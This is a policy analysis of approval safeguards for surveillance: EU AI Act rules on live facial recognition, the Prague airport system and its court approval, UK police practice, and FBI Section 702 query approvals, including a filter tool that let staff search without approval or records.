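Police must assess how the system would affect fundamental rights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the assessment covers how long and how often police will use the system, which groups it will affect, the specific risks to them and how humans will oversee it. Police must also register the system in an EU database, although in urgent cases they may start using it first, if they then register it without undue delay. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a critical essay by two legal scholars, points out that police systems go into a part of the database that the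 public can't see. Journalists therefore couldn't use the database to count these systems.

### Approval, emergencies and deletion

The approver must be a court or an independent administrative authority, and its decision binds the police. It may approve a request only if objective evidence or clear indications satisfy it that the use is necessary and proportionate. The use must be limited to the period, area and people strictly necessary. The approver must also weigh the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm that would occur without the system and the system's effects on everybody's rights.

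Suppose a child disappears near a railway station, and a witness saw her with a man police can identify. Police might ask a judge for permission to scan for both faces at four stations for a week. The judge could approve the two stations on the line the man usually takes, for 48 hours, and refuse the rest. A request to leave the cameras running to find burglars as well should fail, because it has nothing to do with the child.

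If the police can't wait, they may start using live facial recognition at once and request approval within 24 hours. Recital 35 in the Act's preamble limits this exception to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". The police must explain why they didn't ask earlier. If the approver refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

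The deletion rule leaves a gap because, according to the same recital, police don't have to delete input that they acquired legally under another law. If the station's ordinary security cameras had lawfully recorded the footage, police might keep it after a refusal. They could then try an after-the-event search of the same recording, which the Act regulates more lightly.

Police must notify two national regulators, one for AI products and one for data protection, each time they use live facial recognition. These regulators report to the European Commission every year, using a template that includes the number of decisions on requests for authorisation and their results. The Commission must publish annual reports based on the combined data, which should eventually show how often approvers refuse requests.

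### After-the-event searches and the rules that start in December 2027

Article 26(10) governs after-the-event searches for a person suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must obtain approval beforehand or request it within 48 hours, and Verfassungsblog notes that they don't need to show urgency to request it afterwards. The approver can be an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, but unlike Article 5, Article 26(10) doesn't require that authority to be independent.

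Police need no approval to initially identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The detective with a still of the robber could therefore use facial recognition to find his name without approval. Once she had identified him, she would need approval to search a month of station footage for him. Initial identification is one of the most useful things police can do with facial recognition, so figures on approvals would leave out many of their searches.

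To guard against wrong matches, Article 14(5) requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify an identification separately before police act on it. Union or national law can exempt police from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The second check helps only if the person making it forms an independent view, and an officer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree.

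Article 12 requires the system to log, for each use, the start and end times, the database searched, the pictures that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. To check a use against its approval, an auditor would also need the request and the judge's decision, which Article 12 doesn't require the system to record.

Articles 12, 14(5) and 26(10) don't apply yet. They belong to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Article 5 still applies, including its ban on basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on a live match. But police who search stored footage currently need approval only if national law or another EU rule requires it.

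### Prague airport before the court's approval

The Czech Republic provides the best-documented example of Article 5 in practice. Police there were already using live facial recognition at Prague's Václav Havel Airport when the ban began. Sources date the system's introduction to different years between 2015 and 2019, perhaps because it went through several versions.

According to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, police kept the system running illegally from February to August 2025, despite repeated warnings. EDRi's Czech member, Iuridicum Remedium, had campaigned against the system for years and is not neutral. But the text of Article 5 supports the claim of illegality, because no court had approved the use and no Czech law allowed a court to do so. The Czech data protection authority also found problems under existing privacy law, after an inspection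 that took almost four years.

Czech police switched off the facial recognition cameras at Prague Airport on 1 August 2025, six months after the AI Act's ban took effect. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* reports that they cited the need for court approval. The Czech enabling law took effect the same day, and the AI Act's penalty provisions did so a day later. Either might explain why the police complied in August, when the ban alone had not stopped them in February.

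### A year's approval for a whole airport

The enabling law, *Zákon č. 230/2025 Sb* (Sbírka zákonů, 2025), covers only international airports. The public body that runs the system applies to the presiding judge of a high court panel. The application must define the area, the period and the categories of people who may go on the list, and summarise the assessment of effects on rights. The judge has 30 days to decide, can approve part of the request and must give reasons.

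Only the operator takes part in the proceedings, and nobody can appeal. The approval lasts for up to 12 months, and the judge can renew it any number of times. When the operator applies for a renewal, it must tell the judge about the people it has added to the database, so the judge can draw on a record of use when deciding whether to renew.

Within the approved categories, the operator chooses which individuals to add. It can add people suspected or convicted of crimes on the Act's list if the legal conditions for detaining them are met. It can also add suspects in other crimes who meet those conditions and might injure or kill somebody, and missing people whose life or health is in danger. It must tell a data protection officer within 24 hours of adding someone, and the officer can insist on removal. Nobody else outside the operator's own decision-makers is legally required to check each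 name, and by the time the officer sees it, the cameras may already be scanning for that person.

Searching for anybody outside the approved categories requires a separate decision by the judge. The scheme therefore has two tiers, with standing approval for the categories and per-use approval for other named people. For the second tier only, the operator can start searching in an emergency and request approval within 24 hours. The judge then has up to 72 hours to decide after receiving a complete application, so the operator could search for somebody for four days before the judge refused. The police could stop that person on the first day, and deleting the data after a refusal wouldn't undo the stop.

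When the law was still a proposal, EDRi (2024) objected to approving whole categories, arguing that the AI Act requires a decision about each specific person. Article 5 requires approval of "each use", and the recital calls for "express and specific" approval. A year of continuous scanning, with a list the operator keeps changing, is hard to describe as one specific use.

Article 5, however, requires the approver to limit the area, period and "personal scope" of a use, which suggests that one use can cover several people. The Future of Privacy Forum reads personal scope as the categories of people concerned. This makes it defensible to approve a short operation against a defined group, such as a weekend search for six members of a trafficking gang. It gives much less support to an approval that can last a year and be renewed indefinitely. EDRi's reading is stronger, although only the EU's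 Court of Justice can settle the question.

The definition of a single use also affects the statistics. Czech law requires a report to the data protection authority within 72 hours of the start of use. If a year of scanning at an airport counts as one use, it may appear in the Commission's figures as one request and one approval. A country that required a new decision for each weekend could report 52 requests and two refusals for the same amount of scanning. It would look like the heavier user, although its approvers had reviewed the scanning far more often.

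### The Prague High Court's decision

The operator applied in December 2025, and the High Court in Prague approved the system at the end of the month. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* calls this the first practical application of Article 5. The fullest summary is epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), by lawyers at the Prague firm Vych & Partners. The request covered the area beyond the security or passport checks, including the automatic border gates, and selected parts of the public arrival and departure halls.

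The court accepted that the system interferes with privacy but found a pressing public interest in identifying dangerous people early at an international airport. It concluded that ordinary recordings, border checks and increased security could not reliably identify people in time. It also thought that additional physical and random checks would intrude on passengers more. It considered the system proportionate because the cameras cover busy points and leave out rest and shopping areas, few people have access to the results, and a person always evaluates a match.

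The judge had the documents, up to 30 days to decide and the power to refuse, and gave reasons that addressed alternatives. This meets most of the conditions for substantive sign-off. However, the summaries don't report that the judge cut anything from the request, and no opposing party was there to question the operator's claims. One approval can't show whether the judge would have refused a weaker case.

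The court also reasoned that the system carries out targeted detection and doesn't recognise everybody. Only passengers on the list set off an alert, but the cameras process the face of every passenger in view. The law lets the operator store the resulting biometric data for 90 days, although the government had proposed in 2024 to cut this to 30 days for visitors who matched nobody. Police can search the stored data only with a judge's prior permission and when investigating a listed crime. These conditions are stricter than those in Article 26(10).

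According to epravo.cz, the court treated the limited period as a key safeguard against permanent, routine use. But the authorities keep the length of that period secret for security reasons, along with the number and positions of the cameras. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) gives only the legal maximum of 12 months. An outsider who saw the cameras operating therefore couldn't tell whether the approval had expired. Pitterlingová notes in *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport* that the operator can apply again if the system proves effective. The court will then have evidence about the system's effects, though probably only from the operator.

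### Approval by a superintendent in England and Wales

The UK Parliament has passed no law specifically about live facial recognition, so police in England and Wales use it under their general powers, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law. Under national guidance issued in 2022 by the College of Policing, the professional body for police, a superintendent or more senior officer should approve a deployment in writing. In urgent cases an inspector may approve it but must inform a superintendent as soon as practicable.

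The approver must be satisfied that the deployment serves a lawful policing purpose and is necessary and proportionate, and must record why. The written case must also justify the location and who is on the watchlist. These tests resemble those in Article 5, but the approver works for the force that wants to use the cameras.

The guidance followed a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought against South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force had also not properly assessed the effects on privacy or done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The court asked for clearer rules but didn't require approval by a judge. Such rules can restrict a superintendent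 even if nobody outside the force takes part in the decision.

The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson in 2024. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later challenged the force's policy on the technology in the High Court, arguing that it still left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition.

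The British arrangement has a weaker approver than the Czech one, but it is stricter in two other respects.

| | AI Act, Article 5 | Czech airport law | Guidance in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Court or independent authority | High court judge | Superintendent or above in the same force |
| What one approval covers | "Each use" | One airport system for up to 12 months, or one named person | One deployment, usually lasting hours |
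| Emergency | Start first, request approval within 24 hours | Same, but only for named people outside the approved categories | Inspector approves and informs a superintendent |
| Faces that match nobody | No fixed period | Up to 90 days | Immediate deletion |

The Metropolitan Police also publishes the date and place of each deployment, the size of the watchlist, the estimated number of faces scanned, and the numbers of alerts and arrests. Its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 lists more than 3 million faces scanned, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. The force classed ten of the alerts as false, about one in 200. Eight of the ten people were Black, which is a reason for concern, though ten cases are too few to measure bias.

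The records let outsiders check how often and where the force scans crowds, which they can't do at Prague airport. They give much less information about approvals, because a list of deployments leaves out those a superintendent refused and the requests an officer withdrew or cut down. The low number of false alerts is good evidence about the software and the officers who check it, but not about whether each deployment was necessary.

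### Do the exceptions license surveillance or contain it?

Critics argue that Article 5 is presented as a ban but in practice permits live facial recognition. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, the European Parliament had wanted a ban without exceptions, but the final text creates a framework for widespread use. The essay objects that the 16 listed offences have no common European definition, so the same request could be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. Some member states define rape by lack of consent, for example, but France did not when the essay appeared. The essay also warns that "targeted" is vague and could cover people not suspected of a crime.

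Defenders reply that the conditions are meant to be hard to meet. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the overlapping requirements as deliberate. Police need a national law, an assessment and an outside decision before they can lawfully scan anybody, so a government that wants to use live matching must first defend it in parliament. The Czech law supports this argument to some extent, because it confines the system to airports and police would need new legislation to use the same cameras in a town square. Jan Vobořil of Iuridicum Remedium told a Czech newspaper that he considers such an extension very likely.

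The shutdown in Prague, where police switched the system off because they lacked approval, is the best evidence that the approval requirement changed what police did. On 26 February 2026, almost seven months after the shutdown, Expats.cz reported that police were still preparing to restart the system. Passport News' *Prague Airport Halts Facial Recognition System* reports that it had identified 155 fugitives since 2019, or about two a month. At that rate, police may have missed around 14 identifications during the pause, though passport officers might have caught some of those people anyway.

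However, EDRi reports that the police have since reactivated the system under the new law, with the court's approval. A shorter list, fewer cameras or fewer hours of scanning than before August 2025 would be evidence of a lasting effect, but outsiders can't make that comparison because details of the cameras and the period are secret. One approved request also can't show how European approvers behave in general.

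Critics have firmer evidence on facial recognition used after the event. EDRi describes a second Czech police system that compares pictures of unknown people with about 20 million photographs from identity cards and passports, far more than any list of wanted people would contain. Police say they use it to identify the dead, among other things. EDRi warns that they could also use it to identify people at demonstrations, though no such use has been documented. Police who couldn't get approval to scan a demonstration live could film it and search the recording later. Article 26(10) will not forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person until December 2027.

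## FBI searches of intercepted messages under tiered approval

The Prague decision was a single approval, and the authorities keep several of its terms secret. Much more is public about the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the American federal police force and domestic intelligence agency. Its staff search a database of intercepted messages for information about Americans, and since 2021 more and more of these searches have needed approval. The searches involve no AI, but the government has published counts of searches, violations and their causes.

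### How Americans' messages reach the database

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the American government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The government submits its procedures to the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court once a year. If the court approves them, agencies choose the targets themselves and require American communications companies to hand over the messages. The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to its open national security investigations, about 3.67% of all targets in 2024.

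Agencies may not target Americans, but they collect messages that Americans send to targets. FBI staff can then search the data for an American's name, email address or phone number. No judge approves the search, although police would normally need a warrant to get the same emails from the person's provider. Civil liberties groups want to require a warrant for these searches too. An amendment to do so failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 in a 212–212 tie, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

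*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of the rules and the FBI's record of following them. Every search must meet a legal standard. The user must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving unrelated material.

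An FBI agent investigating a foreign hacking group might learn that the group has emailed an engineer at an American water company. She could probably search for the engineer's email address within the files of that case. She could not justify searching for everyone in the company's staff directory, because she has no facts about most of them.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the court had already authorised it until March 2027, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports.

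### Searches before the approval rules

For several years after 2008, Justice Department lawyers found few serious violations. From about 2016 they found many more, often by staff who misunderstood the legal standard. Batch jobs, in which a user searches a whole list of names or addresses in one action and gives one reason for all of them, multiplied these mistakes. The *FISA Section 702 Issue Brief* from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, describes batch searches on more than 70,000 people who had access to FBI systems and facilities. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as staff carried them out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

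In a later case, an analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department officials found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). If the analyst used one term per donor, eight is about one in 2,400. An approver who asked what connected each donor to a foreign government would have had a clear reason to refuse the search.

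FBI staff also searched intercepted messages for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, for suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and for members of Congress. According to Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*, a court document from April 2022 revealed more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. The court warned that it might substantially limit the number of FBI officials with access.

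Many violations were accidents. The FBI's systems could search several databases at once, and these searches included the intercepted messages unless the user opted out. The FBI had chosen this default so that staff wouldn't miss a threat, but it led some users to search the messages of Americans without knowing it.

From 2018, the strictest tier required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the rule. The tier applied only if the user identified a search as this kind, and CDT notes that the default answer in the software was no until 2021.

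Approval inside the FBI might not have worked much better at the time, because an approver who misunderstood the legal standard in the same way as the analyst would have signed the request in good faith. In 2021 the court called the FBI's interpretation of the standard "unreasonably lenient". A year later it described improper searches that FBI staff, sometimes managers, insisted were proper.

### Reforms in date order

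The FBI changed its rules repeatedly from 2019, sometimes on its own initiative and sometimes under pressure from the court or the Justice Department. The table shows the main changes alongside the number of searches for Americans.

| Twelve months to November | Searches for Americans | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Menu of reasons, introduced in 2019, in use; FBI creates an internal audit office |
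| 2021 | 2,964,643 | June to August: systems exclude intercepted messages by default. June: attorney approves batch jobs of 100 or more searches. Autumn: users must write their own reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | March: prior approval for politically or otherwise sensitive searches. New compulsory training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | June: penalties for repeated negligence. September: attorney approves every batch job; users must give reasons before searching |
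| 2024 | 5,518 | April: attorney approves every search for an American; Justice Department audits every one |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Rules of April 2024 continue |

The 2021 total is unusually high because of large batch jobs in one investigation into foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure.

The requirement for users to give a reason went through three versions. From 2019, users who searched for an American had to state a reason before seeing the intercepted messages. They could write their own or pick one from a menu of common situations, such as a person in contact with a lawful target. In September 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice counted as the written statement of facts that the rules required.

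A menu choice takes a second to make and looks the same whether the search was good or bad. An auditor who reads it months later can't tell which target the user meant or how the user knew about the contact. The Record describes an analyst who ran 13 searches to check people for foreign ties and later said she didn't remember why she had run those names. A senior FBI official told reporters that audits often happened several months after a search, which made such details hard to recall.

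The FBI therefore began to require a free-text explanation of the facts behind each search. Users still wrote it after running the search, and Justice Department lawyers found that some had used workarounds to read the results without writing one. The FBI fixed this in September 2023 by making users write the explanation first.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which took effect on 20 April 2024, turned many of these policies into law. It added a requirement for prior authorisation for every search for an American. It also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet legal duties in court cases.

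### Which approver for which search

The level of approval a search needs depends on who is being searched for and whether the search is run as a batch job. Under the rules that followed the 2024 Act, the tiers are as follows.

| Search | Approver |
|---|---|
| A foreigner, outside a batch job | None |
| An American | FBI attorney |
| A batch job of any size | FBI attorney |
| An American religious organisation or a person prominent in one | FBI attorney |
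| An American elected official, political appointee, candidate, political organisation or a person prominent in one, media organisation or journalist | Senior FBI attorney, then the Deputy Director |

The Deputy Director is the FBI's second-in-command. When the FBI searches intercepted messages for a member of Congress, it must also promptly notify the member and congressional leaders, unless this would impede an investigation. The FBI told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that it made no such notifications in the year to April 2025.

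The Act lets either a supervisor or an attorney approve an ordinary search for an American, but the FBI chose to allow only attorneys. The FBI can change this policy, although a government summary, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, presents attorney approval as a legal requirement. The FBI considered letting some trained supervisors approve searches, but in 2025 Deputy Director Dan Bongino decided against it for the time being. A renewal bill that the House passed in April 2026 would have made attorney approval compulsory, but the Senate voted against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

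The law also bars political appointees from approving batch jobs and sensitive searches. The bar doesn't apply to the Deputy Director, whose post counts as a career position. Bongino had not been a career FBI employee before he became Deputy Director, but the FBI appointed him through the usual process for that post.

These are per-use approvals, and under FBI policy they expire within 180 days. Users can search for an American without prior approval if the search could help prevent death or serious injury, but they must write down the facts behind the search, and auditors review it. Between March 2022 and May 2025, staff ran three emergency batch jobs without prior approval.

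To get approval, a user fills out a form and sends it to an attorney in her field office or at headquarters. When she marks a search as concerning an American, she must enter the approver's name and the date of approval before she can continue. If she marks the person as a politician or journalist, the software prompts her to state whether she has both approvals and when the Deputy Director gave his.

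The form is separate from the search system, so the software seems to rely on what the user enters. It can remind a forgetful user, but it probably wouldn't stop one who entered the name of an attorney who had never seen the request. The FBI's audit office later checks whether the named person had the authority to approve the search and whether the search matched the form.

### Compliance in the first year

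Congress ordered the Inspector General's review in the 2024 Act. The office studied the year from 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025, examined internal records and interviewed 26 people. For judgments on individual searches, it relied on lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who reviewed every search that FBI staff had marked as concerning an American. They work outside the FBI but have no direct access to its search systems and use logs that the FBI sends them each week.

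They reviewed about 9,089 searches and found that 127 broke the rules, for a compliance rate of 98.6%. Sixty-eight of the 127 failed the legal standard, and the other 59 met it but broke a procedural rule. The count of searches reviewed includes repeats of the same search term, which the annual totals leave out, and covers different months from those totals.

Typing errors caused 37 of the 68 failures. A user who mistypes a phone number searches for a stranger they have no facts about. Another 13 searches were too broad, nearly always because the user left out a limit in the approved request, such as a restriction to one type of case. In the other 18, the user didn't have enough facts to justify the search.

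Most of the 68 therefore went wrong after approval, when users ran something different from what the attorney had approved. The attorney's review came too early to catch typing errors made at that stage. Software that copied the approved term and limits into the search could prevent many of these errors, and several FBI witnesses wanted the forms built into the system. The Inspector General found that the present system is too old for this.

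The 18 searches with too few facts are better evidence about the approvers, because an attorney could have noticed the problem on the form. One was a formatting error, and if attorneys approved all the other 17, they wrongly approved about one search in 500. That rate doesn't show how good they were at spotting weak requests, because the review gives no count of the requests they refused. Seventeen wrong approvals would be 85% of the weak requests if staff submitted 20, but only about 3% if they submitted 500.

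Another 49 searches met the legal standard but lacked the attorney's approval. Users ran 23 of these in the first two months, while the rule was new and the FBI was still changing the software. Three more had inadequate written reasons, and in all three the user had relied on the exception for threats to life.

### Searches marked as foreign

The 98.6% figure covers only searches that users had marked as concerning Americans. A user who marks an American as a foreigner, by mistake or on purpose, can run the search without approval. To look for such bypasses, the Justice Department lawyers also examined a random sample of 498 searches marked as foreign, and 10,667 more from 18 field offices and one headquarters division.

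They found 66 searches for Americans among these, or 0.6%. One user working from outdated guidance ran 37 of them. Most of the 66 had no approval, though in seven cases the user had obtained approval and then marked the search wrongly.

A rate of 0.6% is low, but it may apply to a large number of searches. For every 100,000 searches marked as foreign, it would mean about 600 searches for Americans that weren't marked as such, nearly five times the 127 violations in the main count. The true total is unknown because the number of foreign searches isn't public and the larger sample came from selected offices. Neither count includes searches through filter tools that bypassed approval and left no record.

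Officials have since used the compliance rate to argue for renewing the law. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), puts the rate at 98.9%, again for searches that FBI staff had identified as concerning Americans. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the FBI's searches were more than 99% compliant. Of the Inspector General's figures, only the 99.3% rate for compliance with the legal standard is that high.

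### Whether approvers examined the requests

The best evidence that approvers weighed requests carefully concerns Paul Abbate, the FBI's Deputy Director until January 2025. He told the Inspector General that he read each request in detail and considered whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Other witnesses confirmed that he regularly asked for briefings and sometimes sent requests back to be narrowed. He refused several requests, though another witness remembered "two or three". Justice Department lawyers found no sensitive search in the review year that failed the legal standard.

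Abbate refused some requests because of "optics", meaning how the search would look. This shows he was willing to say no, but optics aren't part of the legal standard. An approver who worries about appearances may refuse a justified search for a senator whom foreign spies are targeting, and may approve a poorly justified search for an unknown person.

Nobody can check these accounts against a record, because the FBI kept approved requests but did not track refused ones. The Inspector General recommended recording every request and its outcome. The FBI replied that this would take more resources without giving Americans any more privacy, since only approved requests lead to searches. The Inspector General answered that there did not seem to be many requests and that a spreadsheet in the Deputy Director's office would be enough. The Inspector General is right, because without a record of refusals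 an outsider can't tell a careful Deputy Director from one who approves every request. Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, declined an interview, but one witness said he seemed at first to work in a similar way.

Careful review at this level takes time, and several witnesses said some requests waited weeks or months. Such a delay may be acceptable for a search about a politician's long-standing foreign contact, but it would be harmful in a fast-moving case that doesn't yet involve a threat to life.

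An attorney's consent can also lead a user to overlook the need for a higher approval. In one incident, a user correctly wrote on the form that seven searches concerned the media and needed the Deputy Director's approval. The attorney approved them without reminding the user of this requirement. The user then ran all seven without it and didn't mark them as sensitive, so the software didn't prompt the user about the Deputy Director's approval.

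The review doesn't report how long attorneys spend on ordinary requests, but their workload is small enough for them to examine each one properly, since 9,089 searches a year is about 36 per working day across the whole FBI. In 2021 the daily average was more than 8,000, which was too many for any group of attorneys to examine individually, so approval of every search became practical only after the number had fallen.

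Since June 2023, at least one mid-sized field office has gone beyond the rules by requiring written reasons and an attorney's approval for every search of the data, including searches for foreigners. Its attorneys said the work was manageable, and agents there liked the "top cover". An agent with an attorney's approval is safer from blame, which makes her more willing to ask. But if she trusts the attorney to catch any mistake, she may check her own request less carefully.

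### Separating approval from the other reforms

The approval rule for batch jobs has the strongest record. From 2019 to 2021, batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches. Since September 2023, when every batch job began to require an attorney's approval, reviewers have found only two batch searches that failed the legal standard. Staff also ran fewer batch jobs, down from 51 between March and May 2022 to 5 in the same months of 2025. FBI witnesses attributed at least some of this decline to the approval requirement.

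The approval rule probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The number fell from 11 in the summer of 2023 to 1 that autumn, when the FBI extended the approval rule to small batch jobs. In the same month, it also removed the intercepted messages from the multi-database system that staff had used for large batch jobs. Some users may have stopped because searching the messages had become less convenient.

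The timing also suggests that requiring approval for ordinary searches did not cause most of the improvement. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, two years before every search for an American needed approval. It then fell below 1% in the review year. The rule may have contributed to this last drop, as the Justice Department lawyers believe, but the earlier drop must have come from other changes, such as the new default and written reasons. The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any single reform because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years.

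The penalties might also have changed behaviour. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. In one of the six, an employee had marked an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. The FBI suspended all six employees' access to the data and required further training. It referred another employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The Inspector General found that suspension is not automatic and that officials sometimes waive it for simple mistakes, although *Section 702 By the Numbers* claims that every employee involved in a violation loses access immediately.

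In its 2023 brief, CDT argued that these reforms would fail because the FBI had announced better training or tighter rules several times since 2013, and more misuse followed each time. It wanted a judge to approve searches for information about Americans. Audits since then show a much better record than CDT expected. Its argument for approval by a judge still has merit, because the attorneys and the Deputy Director work for the agency that wants the information, and the FBI can relax its own policies. The legal duty to audit every search also expired on 20 April 2026, though the FBI had said in 2025 that it would keep reviewing every search with the Justice Department.

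### Deterrence and missed threats

Improper searches have become rarer partly because staff run fewer searches overall. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of searches for Americans fell to about a twentieth of its 2022 level, and the share that failed the legal standard fell to about a quarter of its 2022 level. If these failure rates apply evenly across searches, running fewer searches prevented more improper ones than the lower failure rate did.

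Part of the earlier fall in searches involved no loss of useful intelligence, because users stopped making searches they had never intended to make after the FBI changed the default in 2021. The court said this change was the only apparent explanation for the steep drop that followed.

The requirement to get an attorney's approval for every search can't explain most of the fall of more than 90% in 2024. It came with the 2024 Act, which took effect more than four and a half months into the counting year. At the average pace of 2023, staff would have run about 22,000 searches before that date, but they ran only 5,518 in the whole year. Even if all of those came before the Act, the pace had already dropped by about three quarters. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* quotes the intelligence agencies' coordinating office as linking the fall to changes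 reflected in the Act. The penalties and batch-job rules of 2023 and the removal of the multi-database tool are likelier causes than the approval requirement.

Several FBI and Justice Department officials worry that staff now avoid searches they ought to run and could miss a threat. They cited the paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of being disciplined, which some staff call "FISA jail". The worry is plausible because many searches find nothing, so an agent may expect an hour of forms and a later audit for no result. However, none of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves. They described what they had heard from colleagues, and no official gave the Inspector General an example of a threat the FBI had missed for this reason. The FBI has not studied why the number of searches fell.

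The number of searches rose by about a third in 2025. ExecutiveGov calls the increase slight, which is fair relative to earlier years, as the total was still 94% below that of 2022. Nextgov/FCW reports that the share of searches that returned any intercepted data fell from 38% to 28%. Staff may have become less afraid to run searches that might find nothing, or they may have chosen their searches less well. A search that finds nothing can still be proper, and it may be useful if it clears somebody.

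In June 2023, one FBI field office began to require an attorney's approval for every search, ten months before the rest of the FBI had to get approval for ordinary searches for Americans. The FBI could compare that office's searches in those months with those of a similar office, which would help to separate the effect of approval from that of the national reforms. Reviewers could also sample closed cases from both offices, ask which searches agents had considered but not run, and check whether those searches would have been lawful and what they would have found.

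## FBI filter tools that ran searches without approval or records

The FBI's compliance figures cover only the actions that its software records as searches. Until early 2025, the FBI's main system for reading intercepted messages had a filter that let staff pick out one person's messages from a larger set. The software didn't treat use of the filter as a search, so staff could use it on an American without a written reason or an attorney's approval, and auditors had no record of it. According to press accounts of a classified ruling from March 2026, the surveillance court has since objected to similar filters at several intelligence agencies.

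### How narrowing a result becomes a new search

Suppose an FBI agent is investigating a foreign hacker whose messages the government lawfully intercepts. She pulls up all 4,000 messages sent to or from his account, which she can do without approval because he is a foreigner. A menu lists the 300 people he has exchanged messages with and the number of messages for each. She clicks on an engineer at an American water company, and the screen shows only the 14 messages between the engineer and the hacker.

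If she had typed the engineer's email address into the search box and marked it as an American's, she would have needed an attorney's approval and a written reason. The filter menu gave her the same 14 messages without either, though a typed search could also have found the engineer's messages to other targets.

The click could reasonably be called sorting, because the agent already had lawful access to all 4,000 messages and could have scrolled until she found the engineer's. But the rules on searching for Americans exist because the government collects messages like the engineer's without a warrant. In practice, much of the engineer's privacy depends on nobody looking for those 14 messages among the thousands of others, and the filter lets an agent find them without reading the rest.

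The Justice Department lawyers who audit the FBI's searches concluded that selecting a participant was a search, partly because of how the software worked. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), they found that this ran a new query on the stored messages, with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the results of the earlier search.

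### How overseers found the filter

The approvals, written reasons, audits and annual count all depended on the software classifying an action as a search. It didn't classify use of the filter as one, so all four safeguards failed. The bypass resulted from the system's design and could happen without anyone intending it.

Checking the log could not have revealed the problem, but the Justice Department lawyers sometimes watch staff use the system during office visits and training. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the lawyers have periodically found functions that break the rules, and that they learned of this one in about August 2024. The table gives the main events since then.

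| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Justice Department lawyers learn of the participants filter and notify the court | Published documents |
| February 2025 | They report that selecting a participant ran a new search | Published documents |
| Early 2025 | FBI switches off the filter | Published documents |
| 18 March 2025 | Court describes the filter in its yearly opinion and approves the FBI's procedures | Published documents |
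| Later in 2025 | FBI restores the filter with records and prompts | Published documents |
| 17 March 2026 | Court objects to further filters but approves another year of collection | Press accounts of a classified ruling |
| April 2026 | Justice Department reportedly appeals | Press accounts |
| 12 June 2026 | Section 702 lapses, but collection continues | Public record |
| 13 September 2026 | Government misses the legal deadline for publishing the 2026 ruling | Senators' letter and press accounts |

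The filter appears to have stayed in use for several months while the lawyers investigated. They could have asked the FBI to switch it off in August and restore it if it turned out to be harmless. That would have inconvenienced staff but prevented more unrecorded searches.

In a short passage on the filter in March 2025, the court noted that the Justice Department lawyers had no historical data to show whether the searches had followed the rules, and that they were asking the FBI what other records might exist. The FBI promised that if it turned the filter back on, it would notify the court and explain how it would follow the rules. It turned the filter back on later that year, after changing the software to record each use as a search and show the usual prompts. The lawyers judged that the new version complied.

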